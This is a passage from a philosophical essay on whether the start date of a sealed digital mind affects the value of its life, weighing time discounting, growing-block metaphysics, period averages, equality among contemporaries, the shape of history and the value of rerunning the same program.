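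A simple principle of this kind subtracts the critical level from a life's welfare and divides the result by 1.01 for each year of delay. With a critical level of 20, a mind with 80 units of welfare adds 60 if it starts now and about 22 if it starts in a century. A mind with 10 units has a life worth living but below the critical level, so it adds −10 now and about −3.7 in a century. The planner will therefore postpone mildly happy minds as well as miserable ones.

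For human beings, we lose very little by accepting the weaker condition. Hardly anyone could have been born in a different century, so we almost never have to choose between two dates for the same person. With stored programs, that choice could become routine. The planner would sometimes have to say that it is better for a mind to start early than for the same mind to start later and have a happier life, even if the later start would make no one else worse off.

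## Earlier minds if the past keeps existing

A planner with no pure time preference could still favour early starts if starting earlier gave a life more of something that matters. In *The Sooner the Better*, Saad suggests that this could be time in existence. On some theories of time, events go on existing after they happen, so an earlier event will have existed for longer by the time everything ends. This may make a good event better and a bad event worse.

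In his example, he can eat a bowl of blueberries at dawn or later in the day and get exactly the same pleasure and nutrition. He does not discuss digital minds in the paper, so applying the argument to Iris goes beyond what he claims. Whether her owner starts her in 2030 or 2130, she will still have fifty years worth one unit of welfare each. The argument that the two starts are equally good assumed that no other difference between them affects their value, but how long her life will have existed might affect it.

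### Theories of what exists

Philosophers disagree about whether past and future things are as real as present ones. According to presentism, only present things exist. Merricks writes in *Growing Block* that, on this view, things that exist only at other times are like things that exist only in fiction, in that there are no such things. According to the static block theory, a form of eternalism, past, present and future things all exist, and no moment is objectively the present.

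The growing block theory lies between these two. It holds that the past and present exist, the future does not, and reality grows as new events happen. C. D. Broad first set it out in 1923. *Making sense of the growing block view* quotes him as writing that "the sum total of the existent is continually augmented by becoming". The shrinking block theory holds the reverse, that the present and future exist and events stop existing once they have happened.

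If time has a beginning and an end, the theories have these implications for Iris:

| Theory | How long an event exists | Start that makes Iris's life exist for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | While it is happening | Neither |
| Static block | Its date makes no difference | Neither |
| Growing block | From when it happens until the end of time | 2030 |
| Shrinking block | From the beginning of time until it is over | 2130 |

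The growing block theory has a "live" and a "dead" version. On the live version, Iris's happiness in 2030 still exists in 2130, as real and valuable as when she felt it. On the dead version, the event still exists but has lost its value. This might be because events stop being concrete when they become past, or because consciousness needs causation, which occurs only at the edge of the block, where new events arrive. The shrinking block theory has the same two versions. On the live version, future events have their value before they happen, while on the dead version they gain it only when they happen.

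The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a moving spotlight theory, on which all times exist but only one is objectively present, and which time is present keeps changing. Saad groups versions of this theory with the other theories according to which events are live. For example, he treats a version on which past and present events are live, but future ones are not, as a kind of live growing block.

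### Five mornings with an Oracle

Saad presents his argument as a story. On five mornings, an Oracle whose advice is always good wakes him and asks him to think about when to eat his blueberries. She wipes his memory each night and tells him less each morning, until he knows no more about time than we do.

On the first morning she tells him that the live growing block theory is true, that time is finite, and that Amplification is true. Amplification is the principle that if two good or bad events are alike in every relevant way except how long they will have existed, the one that exists for longer has more value or disvalue. It follows that he should eat the blueberries at once.

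On the second morning she doesn't mention Amplification, and he has doubts about it. But he finds it more credible than Attenuation, the opposite principle that an event has less value or disvalue the longer it exists. The serious alternative is that how long an event exists doesn't affect its value, which gives him no reason to wait. So the earlier meal still has a higher expected value. On the third morning she doesn't say whether the growing block is live or dead. If it is dead, the two meals are equally good, so his choice depends only on which meal is better if it is live.

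On the fourth morning he learns only that time is finite, so he has to consider every theory. Presentism and the static block are neutral, but the live shrinking block favours the later meal. He therefore needs a reason to find the growing block more credible than the shrinking block, and he gives several. Most of us think that the future is open in a way the past is not, which fits a growing block. A real past also explains what makes it true that there were dinosaurs. On the shrinking block, the future is completely settled and nothing in reality corresponds to truths about the past. He also finds some support in physics, because some versions of quantum mechanics have laws that generate the future from the past but do not straightforwardly generate the past from the future.

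Casati and Torrengo defend the shrinking block on the grounds that it accounts for truths about the future, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. Saad replies that common sense includes only a few such truths, whereas the theory supplies a complete set. He also says that philosophers generally don't take the theory seriously. PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers, provides some evidence for this, since the question about what exists in time offers presentism, the growing block and eternalism, but not the shrinking block.

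### A century's delay in numbers

Suppose time ends on a fixed date, and a happy life like Iris's gains *b* units of value for each year it exists. Suppose also our credence, or degree of confidence, is 5% in the live growing block and 1% in the live shrinking block. These numbers are illustrative, and Saad does not give any.

| Theory | Credence | Effect of starting 100 years earlier | Effect × credence |
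|---|---|---|---|
| Live growing block | 5% | +100*b* | +5*b* |
| Live shrinking block | 1% | −100*b* | −1*b* |
| All others | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | +4*b* |

Starting Iris in 2030 adds an expected 4*b* units of value. But if her life is miserable and the misery gets worse by *b* units for each year it exists, starting her early is worse by 4*b*, and an owner who can't prevent the life should postpone it.

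The table's figures apply if Amplification is true. Suppose instead that we give Amplification 20% credence, a version of Attenuation on which the life loses *b* units a year 5%, and the view that length of existence makes no difference the remaining 75%. The expected advantage of the early start is then (0.20 − 0.05) × 4*b*, or 0.6*b*.

Saad thinks that cosmology strengthens his case, because on some models the past is far shorter than the future. But this does not seem to help in a choice between two fixed dates. If value accrues steadily, creating Iris in 2030 instead of 2130 adds a hundred years of existence on the growing block and removes a hundred on the shrinking block, however long the past and future are.

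These sums depend on how far a life is from the end of time or from its beginning, not on the calendar year. If we moved all of history a century later, along with the beginning and end of time, every life would exist for exactly as long as before, and nothing would change in value. The argument is therefore an objection to single-life invariance, but not to this kind of whole-history invariance.

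Saad limits his conclusion to cases where other things are equal. He doesn't claim that a slight pleasure today is better than a great one tomorrow, and he says that his argument falls far short of supporting a discount rate. A further calculation helps explain why, assuming that we are certain of the live growing block, that time will last another ten billion years, and that every unit of welfare gains value at the same yearly rate. A life delayed by a century would exist for a hundred fewer years out of about ten billion, which lowers its value by at most one part in a hundred million. A mind with 50.000001 units of welfare in 2130 would still be better than one with 50 units in 2030. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the delay would lower the life's value by about 63%.

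### If time never ends

Saad has to allow for the possibility that time is infinite. If the future is endless and the growing block theory is true, Iris's life will exist forever whichever year she starts. The two starts may then seem equally good, because the infinite durations are equal. But on some proposals for comparing infinite amounts of value, starting her in 2030 is better, because her life will exist at every time it would have with the later start, and for an extra century as well.

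He doesn't claim to know whether such proposals are right, and relies instead on a principle he calls Dominance: we should prefer an option if, in expectation and given our evidence, it is not worse than the alternative and may be better. He argues that the early start is better if the life will exist for a finite time, and that it may be better and is not worse if the life will exist for an infinite time. So the owner should prefer 2030. He uses the same principle to extend the argument from pleasure to other goods, such as satisfied desires. Even if we doubt that these gain value by existing for longer, earlier is the better choice as long as they might gain value and don't lose it.

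The first step needs more support than it may seem to. On the growing block, an early start makes Iris's life exist for a longer finite time only if time will end. On the shrinking block, a late start does so only if time had a beginning. If all infinite durations count as equal, the expected gain from the early start is

100*b* × (0.05 × chance that time ends − 0.01 × chance that time began)

Someone who is 90% sure that time began but only 10% sure that it will end gets 100*b* × (0.005 − 0.009), or −0.4*b*, so she should start Iris in 2130. Saad avoids this result because he finds a finite past and a finite future about equally plausible. Someone who thinks time began with the Big Bang and will never end won't agree. She could still reach his conclusion if she thinks one infinite duration can be better than another, since the extra century would then count even in an endless future.

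### Existing for longer and feeling for longer

Saad points out that events on the growing block have two kinds of duration, how long they take to happen and how long they will have existed. Amplification can sound obvious because a two-hour pleasure is usually better than a one-hour pleasure, but our intuitions about pleasure don't distinguish between the two kinds of duration. Saad replies to this objection that on the live version, past events exist in the same way as present ones, so if longer existence at the edge of the block adds value, longer existence further back should too.

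This analogy seems weak. A pleasure that lasts a second hour contains a second hour of pleasure, but a century after Iris's life ends, it still contains only fifty years of experience. In a blog post about the growing block and eternalism, Pruss (2025) distinguishes between existing and existing at a time. On the growing block view, a happy day in 2030 is still part of reality in 2130, but it is not happening in 2130, and Iris doesn't feel it again.

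Orilia (2025), in *Is Presentism Morally More Desirable than Eternalism?*, imagines a dialogue on a related point. The eternalist says that suffering matters morally only as long as it continues, and that past suffering exists but does not continue. The presentist answers that the continuation of a torture is just a sequence of moments of torture, all of which exist if eternalism is true. This answer counts against Amplification, because a torture that consists of ten moments still consists of ten moments after a century in the block.

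Even so, Saad only needs Amplification to be more credible than Attenuation, not likely. Someone who gives the analogy a little weight should therefore slightly prefer starting Iris in 2030. But anyone who rejects the analogy entirely can treat the two principles as equally baseless, and then the expected difference disappears.

### Old pains and early cakes

When a pain stops, we are relieved that it is over. If the live growing block is true, this relief seems misplaced, because the pain still exists and is as bad as it ever was. If Amplification is also true, the relief seems even more misplaced, because the pain's disvalue keeps growing. A toothache from 1530 would still be getting worse, although nobody has felt it for centuries.

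Saad's Oracle says that if reality is like this, we will have to change our attitudes. That is a reasonable answer from an Oracle, who knows what reality is like, but the rest of us can take our relief as evidence that either the live growing block theory or Amplification is false.

The presentist in Orilia's dialogue thinks we should hope that presentism is true, because the pain of someone tortured in a concentration camp would then no longer be part of reality. His opponent replies that what matters is what has happened, not whether it still exists. She asks him to compare our world, assuming all its past pain still exists, with a world where the past no longer exists but whose history is the same except for one additional broken toe. If the broken toe is enough to make the second world worse, the continued existence of past pain can hardly matter. The presentist answers that such reactions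 may reflect how we judge more than what is true.

In a similar test, Iris would stub her toe once if she started in 2030, but not if she started in 2130. An owner who thinks this makes the later start better gives a hundred extra years of existence less weight than a stubbed toe. That judgment is compatible with Saad's conclusion, since Saad doesn't specify how strong the preference for an earlier start should be, but it suggests that few of us feel much preference for it.

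Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Saad, but Pruss (2025), in *Growing Block and a time bias*, uses similar reasoning for the opposite purpose. If you live to 70 and eat a chocolate cake at 10, your life includes that happy event for the next 60 years, but if you eat it at 50, your life includes it for only 20. So on the growing block, we seem to have a good reason to want good things early in life and bad things late. Pruss thinks we surely have no such reason, and concludes that this is some evidence against the growing block. A defender of the theory could reject Amplification instead.

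Pruss counts only the years within a person's own life. A happy day at the end of Iris's tenth year has forty years of her life after it, whether she starts in 2030 or 2130. So his way of counting would give her owner a reason to put the best experiences near the beginning of her life, but no reason to start her life sooner.

### The price of a live past

The live version of the growing block theory also makes it hard to know what time it is. Suppose Iris starts in 2030 and thinks, in 2040, that she is at the edge of the block. On the live version, that thought still exists in 2130 and is still conscious, but by then it is false. She could not tell from her experience whether she was at the edge or far behind it. A dead version, in which past thinkers are not conscious, avoids this problem because anyone who is conscious must be at the edge.

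A philosopher who likes the growing block therefore has a reason to prefer the dead version, on which an early start has no advantage. But the dead version has its own difficulties. Miller, in *The New Growing Block Theory*, argues that accepting a "shrivelling past" erodes the theory's supposed advantage over presentism. Saad similarly says that a dead past is a poor basis for truths about events that were once live. He also notes that rival theories have problems about knowledge. On the static block, for instance, there is no objective present, so all our judgements about which time is objectively present are false.

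Relativity is a difficulty for both versions. If reality has an edge, one observer must be right about which distant events are happening now, but nothing in special relativity picks out that observer. Saad thinks philosophers have answered this objection. According to *Making sense of the growing block view*, the growing block also has a little support from causal set theory, an approach to quantum gravity, because some physicists working on it describe its dynamics in terms similar to Broad's. Even if the objection stands, it also applies to the shrinking block, which needs an edge too. If relativity made us divide both our credences by a hundred, starting Iris in 2030 would still have an advantage, though it would fall from 4*b* to 0.04*b*.

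We may be suspicious of the argument precisely because it survives such a cut. The owner's preference could depend on which of two theories she finds slightly more credible, even though she thinks both are almost certainly false, and probably no one can judge such small differences reliably. Unfamiliar theories of time could also matter when credences are this small. Saad replies that any such theory that favours earlier events has a mirror image that favours later ones, so they will tend to cancel out. But if the credences in the familiar theories were tiny too, the unfamiliar ones would have to cancel almost exactly.

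Other unlikely views about value can also break the tie. Someone might have 1% credence that history is better if happiness rises over time, which could favour starting Iris in 2130. Saad sets such views aside by requiring other things to be equal, but Iris's owner would have to weigh them against the growing block theory. Starting Iris in 2030 because of Saad's argument is a reasonable bet, but it does not make her life any more valuable if presentism or the static block theory is true.

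## A happy mind beside poorer people, or after them

Saad's argument depends on how long a life will have existed by the end of time. Timing might instead matter because of who else is alive. Suppose ten people live in a first period, each with a lifetime welfare of 5, and ten others live in a second period, each with 15. Each person's life spans exactly one period. A digital mind with a welfare of 20 can live in either period. It is sealed off, so its timing doesn't affect anyone else's welfare.

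| | Mind in the first period | Mind in the second period | Better period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 220 | 220 | Neither |
| Average over all time | 10.48 | 10.48 | Neither |
| Sum of the two periods' averages | 21.36 | 20.45 | First |
| Gap between the mind and each contemporary | 15 | 5 | Second |

The mind adds 20 to the total in either period, and the all-time average is also the same, at 220 units divided among 21 individuals. The last two rows favor different periods, although they rest on the same numbers. The mind raises the average by (20 − 5) ÷ 11, or about 1.36, in the first period and by (20 − 15) ÷ 11, or about 0.45, in the second. The further the mind is above its contemporaries, the more it raises the period's average and the more unequal it makes the period.

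### Averages over all time and period by period

*Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982) distinguishes six versions of average utilitarianism. One adds up the happiness in each life and averages those totals over every life in history, which gives the second row of the table. Another averages happiness over the people alive at each moment and adds up those averages, which gives the third row. Others also average over times. Averaging the two periods' averages gives 10.68 for the early mind and 10.23 for the late one, so the early mind still ranks higher.

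Hurka found serious objections to every version. Suppose lives so far have contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, and future lives will contain 90,000. On the all-time average, it would be better if nobody had any more children, even though the children's lives would be very happy. If we add up the averages at each moment instead, future generations add to the total, which favours having children. But this version implies that, in a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units a year, it would be better if a person who enjoys only 900 died immediately.

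Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, avoids the second result by averaging lifetime welfare among people born in the same year. Dying early can't take a person out of that average, and it usually lowers her lifetime welfare. On the all-time average, the value of a new life also depends on the welfare of the dead, such as the ancient Egyptians, and Grill wants to avoid that too.

On Grill's view, moving a birth can change the value of an outcome even if everyone's welfare stays the same. In one of his examples, two people with 90 units of welfare each are born in the first year and one person with 10 is born in the second, so the yearly averages add up to 90 + 10 = 100. If one of the happy people is born in the second year instead, they add up to 90 + 50 = 140. Parfit thought it absurd that mere timing could matter in this way. Grill replies that it seems better for all generations to do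 well than for some to do well and others badly, even if the same lives are lived in both cases, and that an epoch in which every life had low welfare would be tragic.

This idea about whole epochs only weakly supports starting the digital mind early, though it is appealing. Starting the mind in the first period raises that period's average from 5 to 6.36, but the ten people living then still have 5 each. They never meet the mind and gain nothing from it.

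The first period is preferable even if the mind is unhappy. A mind with a welfare of −20 would lower the first period's average by about 2.27 and the second's by about 3.18, so it too should live among the poorer people. Grill, however, would not average lives with negative welfare. The number of contemporaries also matters. If the first period contained a thousand people with 5 units each, the happy mind would raise their average by only 0.015, and the second period would be better.

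Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) argue in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that contemporaries can be as irrelevant as the dead to the choice to have a child. An ancient Mesoamerican making that choice had no more reason than we do to consider the welfare of the Egyptians, although they were alive when she was. The same is true of aliens too far away for a message to reach them within a human lifetime. And if other species count, a couple might have a reason not to conceive in a year when cicadas hatch, because their happy child would raise the average of a smaller group more. Relativity is a further difficulty because observers can disagree about which distant lives belong to the same period.

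Their most damaging objection is that an outcome can score higher on Grill's view even though it is worse for everyone. In their example, two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one with 11 in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to a score of 37. Now suppose that the person with 21 is born in the second period instead, and that everyone loses one unit. The averages become 30 and 15, so the score rises to 45.

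The digital mind can produce the same result. Suppose that starting it early made it and each of the twenty people 0.4 units worse off. The early start would still score higher, at about 20.56 compared with 20.45 for the late one. The possible objection that human beings born at different dates are different people is much less plausible for a stored program.

Grill accepts averaging only for future lives. He thinks the welfare of people who already exist matters in itself, so its importance shouldn't depend on how others are doing. Many people will want to say the same about a digital mind that hasn't started yet, at least once they have decided to run it and are only choosing when.

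### Equality between contemporaries

Egalitarians usually compare whole lives. Wagland quotes Nagel's view that equality concerns the quality of people's lives from birth to death, not the distribution of particular rewards at some time. On this complete lives view, when the digital mind is created makes no difference to inequality. The mind has 15 units more than ten of the people and 5 more than the other ten, whichever group it lives alongside.

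McKerlie, in *Equality and Time*, describes another view, which he calls the simultaneous segments view. It compares the parts of different lives that happen at the same time. On this view, we should minimise the sum of the inequality at each time. If welfare is spread evenly over each life, we can use lifetime figures to compare the two dates. An early mind creates ten gaps of 15 units, or 150 in all, while a late one creates ten gaps of 5, or 50.

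Two people, X and Y, who live through the same two decades show why someone might prefer this view:

| | First decade | Second decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranks | X has 15, Y has 5 | X has 15, Y has 5 |
| Swapped ranks | X has 15, Y has 5 | X has 5, Y has 15 |
| Equality throughout | X has 10, Y has 10 | X has 10, Y has 10 |

On the complete lives view, swapping ranks is as good as equality throughout, because X and Y each end up with 20. But X and Y are very unequal in both decades, and the later reversal doesn't change that. If that inequality is unjust, we need a view like McKerlie's to explain why.

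*Non-Egalitarianism* uses principles about time to argue that equality has no value at all. One premise is that it doesn't matter how evenly a person's welfare is spread over her own life. This seems to make swapped ranks as good as equality throughout. Another premise is that events with the same non-evaluative properties have the same value, so a decade in which X has 5 and Y has 15 is as good as one in which their places are reversed. If we can add up the values of successive decades, swapped ranks are also as good as fixed ranks, so fixed ranks are as good as equality.

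Defenders of the complete-lives view can deny that we may value the decades separately, while defenders of McKerlie's view can say that evening out X's and Y's lives matters when it also removes the gaps between them. Both replies seem reasonable, but only McKerlie's view gives a reason to start the digital mind later.

Galanis and Veneziani, in *Equality of when?*, also consider comparing corresponding segments of lives, such as one person's youth with another's, even if they were young in different centuries. *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003) proposes matching segments by rank, comparing the best part of one life with the best part of another. Neither method requires the segments to happen at the same time, so neither favours a particular date for creating the mind.

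The case for waiting looks weaker when we consider other options. Running the mind in an empty third period, or never running it, would create no gaps between contemporaries, so equality among contemporaries would count in favor of either option. An egalitarian can say that other values outweigh equality here, but it is odd to think that the mind's solitude would be an improvement even in one respect. The twenty people don't know that the mind exists, and it takes nothing from them.

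Tarsney and colleagues point to a more plausible kind of equality, one that applies only between people in certain relationships, such as trading with one another or belonging to the same political community. It makes sense that a new child's neighbours should matter more than ancient Egyptians if the child will live among them as an equal or an inferior. Such relationships usually hold between contemporaries, which may explain why inequality between people alive at the same time seems bad. A sealed mind has no such relationships in either period, so this view gives no reason to postpone creating it.

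Some people who think they care about equality may really care about priority, the idea that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. *Dimensions of Equality* (McKerlie 2001) argues that applying priority to particular times is easier to defend than applying equality to them. Priority depends on how badly off someone is, not on how they compare with others. The digital mind is equally well off at either date, so priority gives its welfare the same weight and provides no reason to delay creating it.

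Digital minds could also be so happy that waiting to create them would hardly reduce the gap. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution limits human pleasures through hunger, boredom and tolerance, and that designers could loosen these limits. If the mind had 1,000 units, it would be 995 above the people in the first period and 985 above those in the second. Postponing it would reduce the inequality between contemporaries by only about 1%, compared with two-thirds in the original example.

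The speed of digital minds also makes it harder to measure inequality at a time. Suppose a mind lives fifty felt years in one calendar year, with each felt year worth one unit of welfare, while the people beside it get one unit each. The mind gets 49 units more than each of them that year, but there is no gap in welfare per felt year. Shulman and Bostrom think felt time is the right measure of how much a mind gains from a longer life. That leaves open whether to compare the mind with slower contemporaries by calendar year or by felt year.

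### The shape of a life

The order of good and bad things may also give us a reason to care about timing. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with deprivation and struggle and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Most people think the improving life is better, even if both lives contain the same amount of momentary welfare.

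The philosopher Michael Slote had explained such judgements by giving more weight to what happens late in life. Velleman doubts that timing alone explains them. Suppose a politician can have ten years of success either in his thirties or in his fifties, and knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent. He would care much more if he learned that the later success would complete a long rise, or that the earlier one would come just before a sudden decline.

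So Velleman thinks what matters is an event's place in the story of a life. In one of his examples, a person has ten unhappy years of marriage, then either divorces and at once begins a happy second marriage, or becomes happy as the first marriage matures. The welfare in each year could be the same either way, but if the first marriage lasts, the bad years become the foundation of something good.

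Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, offers a simpler explanation, that welfare at the end of a life contributes more to the value of that life than welfare at any other point. We don't have to choose between these theories to decide when to start a digital mind, because a life that climbs from misery to success has the same shape whether it takes place in the first period or the second. The idea of shape gives us a reason to prefer one date only if we apply it to history.

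### The shape of a history

Average welfare rises from 6.36 in the first period to 15 in the second if the mind is created early, and from 5 to 15.45 if it is created late. Someone who thinks that a history is better the more it improves should therefore prefer the late start, as should someone who gives later welfare more weight (the opposite of pure time preference).

In *The Shape of History*, Masny asks whether an improving history is better than a declining one when both contain the same people with the same welfare, but at different times. Many people think it is. Frances Kamm and Larry Temkin hold that a person's life is better if it improves over time, and Franz Brentano defended the general principle that improvement is good. But Masny argues that these ideas are implausible when applied to history.

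In one of his objections, Masny imagines a world in which people are like mayflies. Each generation dies without a trace before the next one hatches, and natural disasters determine how well each generation lives. Welfare rises over time if the disasters become rarer and falls if they become more common. Masny thinks these two histories are equally good. He says the same about an otherwise stable world in which fruit and vegetables slowly become either more delicious or blander.

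The sealed mind closely resembles the mayfly example, because it has no more contact with the other lives than one mayfly generation has with the next. If we agree with Masny about the mayflies, the steeper rise in average welfare gives us little reason to run the mind in the second period.

Caring about the pattern itself also has a consequence that is hard to accept. Lowering the first ten people's welfare from 5 to 4 would make history better in one respect, because welfare would then rise more steeply over time, although ten people would be worse off and nobody would be better off.

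Masny doubts that Velleman's account of stories applies across generations, though it might seem to, since a later generation can learn from an earlier one's mistakes or complete its work. Learning from your own misfortune may redeem it, but what we have learned from centuries of discrimination doesn't cancel the harm to its victims. In any case, a sealed mind can't learn from the ten people in the first period or complete their work.

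Masny thinks an improving history is usually better for a different reason. In declining histories, people tend to neglect or destroy valuable parts of their culture, such as artworks, traditions and relations of equality, and he considers these failures bad in themselves. In one of his examples, a society becomes more equal because it happens to discover new resources. In another, people start out equal but let their equality decline. The second history seems worse, even if both contain equally long periods of equality, because people lost something they should have preserved.

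On this view, the two dates for the sealed mind are equally good, since it neither preserves nor destroys anything. An unsealed mind in the first period might keep alive a language that would otherwise die out before the second. The early start would then be better because of what the mind did.

*Cross-temporal dependency, value bounds and superintelligence*, a post on the GreaterWrong forum, suggests that gradual improvement might be better than abrupt improvement, but doesn't claim that it is. If so, a sudden leap to superintelligence might reduce the value of everything that comes later, even if it caused no harm. The main support comes from personal change, where someone who improves through effort keeps more of her earlier intentions and desires than someone who improves by taking a pill. A sealed mind's arrival can't break this kind of continuity, because the mind has none with the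 people who live before it.

### Good for whom?

A person can benefit from an improving life because the whole life is theirs, but it is much less clear who benefits from an improving history. In the two-period example, nobody lives in both periods. The first ten people never see the improvement, the second ten never experienced what came before, and the mind has 20 units either way.

We can't easily say that humanity itself benefits. Masny quotes Toby Ord, who compares our species to a sixteen-year-old just coming into its power, but Velleman's discussion of cows suggests why this comparison can mislead. Velleman assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, and so can't care about the order in which good and bad things happen to it. He concludes that no sequence of moments can be better for the cow than another, even though individual moments can be good or bad for it.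 Humanity as a whole doesn't have even a cow's momentary point of view, though many individual human beings care about its future.

Velleman's requirement may be too strict. Many people think a cow with ten good years is better off than a cow with one, whether or not cows can think about their lives as a whole. The idea that a life's shape benefits the person who lives it is also controversial. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* criticises an argument that a life's shape can be good for us without being good for us at any particular time.

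Someone who values an improving history can say instead that it is better impersonally, without being better for anyone. Masny takes this approach. He accepts that if a declining history destroyed enough valuable things, an improving one could be better, even if the same people would all have less welfare in it. A person-affecting view rules out any such reason for the late start.

### Moving everyone together

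Period averages, equality among contemporaries and the shape of history can all give reasons to move a single life to another time. Anyone who accepts these reasons must reject single-life invariance but can still accept whole-history invariance. If all twenty people and the mind lived a century later, the mind would have the same contemporaries, and the gaps and the rise in welfare would be the same size. A discounting planner might instead use birth-date dependent principles, in which the date itself matters.

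Grill's view needs one qualification, because he divides history into calendar years. Suppose one mind with 10 units of welfare starts in September 2030 and another with 30 starts in March 2031. The yearly averages, 10 and 30, add up to 40. If everything happens six months later, both minds start in 2031, and the average for that year is 20. The value halves, although the minds' welfare, their order and the interval between them are unchanged.

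Grill recommends a moving average partly to avoid such sharp lines. If each year's figure is the average for everyone born within fifteen years on either side, the two minds contribute 640 before the shift and 620 after it, a difference of about 3%. Shorter periods would make the difference even smaller. Alternatively, if the boundaries between periods moved with the lives, shifting the whole history would change nothing.

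## The same digital life run a second time

Suppose Alice's sealed life has already run once, from 2030 to 2070, and was worth 10 units. Someone proposes running the same program again in 2130 with the same inputs. Every thought and feeling would recur in the same order, and the second Alice would know nothing of the first. In the earlier cases, a life ran only once, either earlier or later. Here it would run twice, so we need to know how much value the second run adds.

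Kent designed his thought experiment mainly to ask how much value is added by running the same digital life again. If each run adds its full value, running Alice N times is as good as running N different people, and probably cheaper, because it takes one brain scan instead of N. He uses "replication inferiority" for the view that repeats are worth less than different lives, and "replication futility" for the view that repeats add nothing.

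| | One run | Two runs | Added by the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Replication inferiority | 10 | Between 10 and 20, say 15 | 5 |
| Replication futility | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, asks the same question about a whole cosmos whose history happens twice. He also lists the possibility that the repeat makes things worse, in which case two runs of Alice would be worth less than 10.

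### Why a repeat might add less

Returns usually diminish because we get tired of things, which is why we enjoy the eleventh orange less than the first. That reason doesn't apply to the Alices, because no Alice remembers an earlier run and nobody outside meets any of them. Kent still has the intuition that repeats are worth less. He would be happy to be promised an extra year of life in an emulation, but hardly more grateful to learn that other emulations would repeat the same year exactly.

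He also suggests that it may be unjust to give Alice many lives when other people could have had one each. That is a reason to run Bob instead in 2130, if Bob is available. If the computer would otherwise sit idle, running Alice again doesn't deprive anyone else of a life, and her second run could still be worth the full 10.

The intuition behind futility is that once we have run Alice's life, running it again adds nothing of value. Kent points out that someone can believe this and still accept that the second run has experiences of its own. He finds a hint of the same view in Parfit, who thought that being replaced by two duplicates would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it doubles the years to be lived. The hint is weak because Parfit was asking what duplication is worth to the original person, and his duplicates could meet and lead different lives.

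Schwitzgebel argues against futility with a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds. It swims happily around a ring-shaped pool, and each circuit is exactly like the last. If we stopped it and explained the situation, it would still want to see what is around the next bend, and he thinks it would be right to. Similarly, if futility is true, switching off the second Alice in 2150, halfway through her forty years, would lose nothing of value, which is hard to believe. But both examples involve a life already under way, and before a run starts, nobody exists who could be disappointed. Someone who thinks a being has claims only once it exists could object to stopping the rerun and still see no reason to start it.

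Futility looks less plausible when the life is miserable. If Alice's first run was worth −10, it seems monstrous to say that repeating her suffering would do no harm. A defender could apply futility only to happy lives, but would then have to explain why miserable lives are different. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) raises a similar dilemma for Ben Bramble's view that purely repetitive pleasures add nothing to a person's life. Either pleasure and pain affect well-being in implausibly different ways, or a life of eternal pleasure can be no better for someone than a life of eternal suffering.

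### Duplication and unification

Kent also considers a more radical reason for futility. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, perhaps it doesn't matter how many times or in how many places the same processing occurs. The two runs would then produce one set of experiences, and effectively one life. He asks us to imagine splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise. If we can't say whether the result is one computer running the program or several running it in parallel, it is less obvious that two separate machines must produce two sets of experiences. He admits that the idea is less intuitive for runs at different times, but thinks we understand the flow of time too poorly to rule it out.

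Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, had already argued against this idea. He imagines two brains in identical states. According to Duplication, there are two streams of experience, though neither subject could tell them apart. According to Unification, there is only one stream, and the extra brain is redundant. (He treats the number of persons as a separate question.)

Bostrom's ethical argument is that, if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain. Torturing someone would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere whatever we do. Unification would then imply that we could never cause any pain or pleasure, a conclusion he thinks we should reject.

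He also argues that if identical experiences count only once, it becomes hard to explain how we learn anything from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 K when it is really 2.7 K. We can trust our own measurements because correct ones are far more common. Counting identical experiences only once would remove that difference in number.

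The ethical argument from infinity also counts against the view that a repeat adds no value even though, contrary to Unification, it contains new experiences. If that view is right and Alice's life already occurs in some distant galaxy, then her run in 2030 added no value either. A defender could count only repeats on Earth, but it is hard to see why a copy's location should matter if its date doesn't.

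Bostrom also answers the puzzle about wires. An imaginary line down a wire changes nothing, because current could still cross the line if something blocked one side. Inserting insulation creates two systems, because each half would then respond separately to different inputs. Runs in 2030 and 2130 are clearly separate by this test, since an engineer could change an input to one without affecting the other.

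Bostrom found only one defender of Unification in print, Zuboff (1990). In *One Self*, Zuboff imagines you and a duplicate exchanging your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person had both bodies all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, however we describe the exchange.

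Bostrom and Shulman likewise hold that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. That doesn't show that two runs are twice as valuable, because someone who accepts replication inferiority can agree that the rerun doubles the amount of experience and still put the total value at 15. Unification allows much less disagreement about the total, because if the rerun creates no new experience, a hedonist has nothing to add to the original 10.

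### One Alice or two

Even if a rerun produces a second set of experiences, they might belong to the same individual or to a new one. Suppose Alice and Bob have each had one run worth 10, and Alice's is then run again. On the total view, the rerun adds 10 either way. On the average view, it leaves the average at 30 ÷ 3 = 10 if it creates a third individual, but raises it to 30 ÷ 2 = 15 if it counts as more life for Alice. On a critical-level view that deducts 2 once for each individual, the rerun adds 8 if it creates a new individual and 10 if it doesn't.

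Researchers have no agreed way of counting digital minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, considered giving participants a criterion for distinguishing one digital mind from another, but struggled to find a suitable one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. This could separate instances of an AI that pursue different goals, but the two Alices have exactly the same beliefs and desires, so we would still have to decide whether they are one bundle occurring twice or two bundles.

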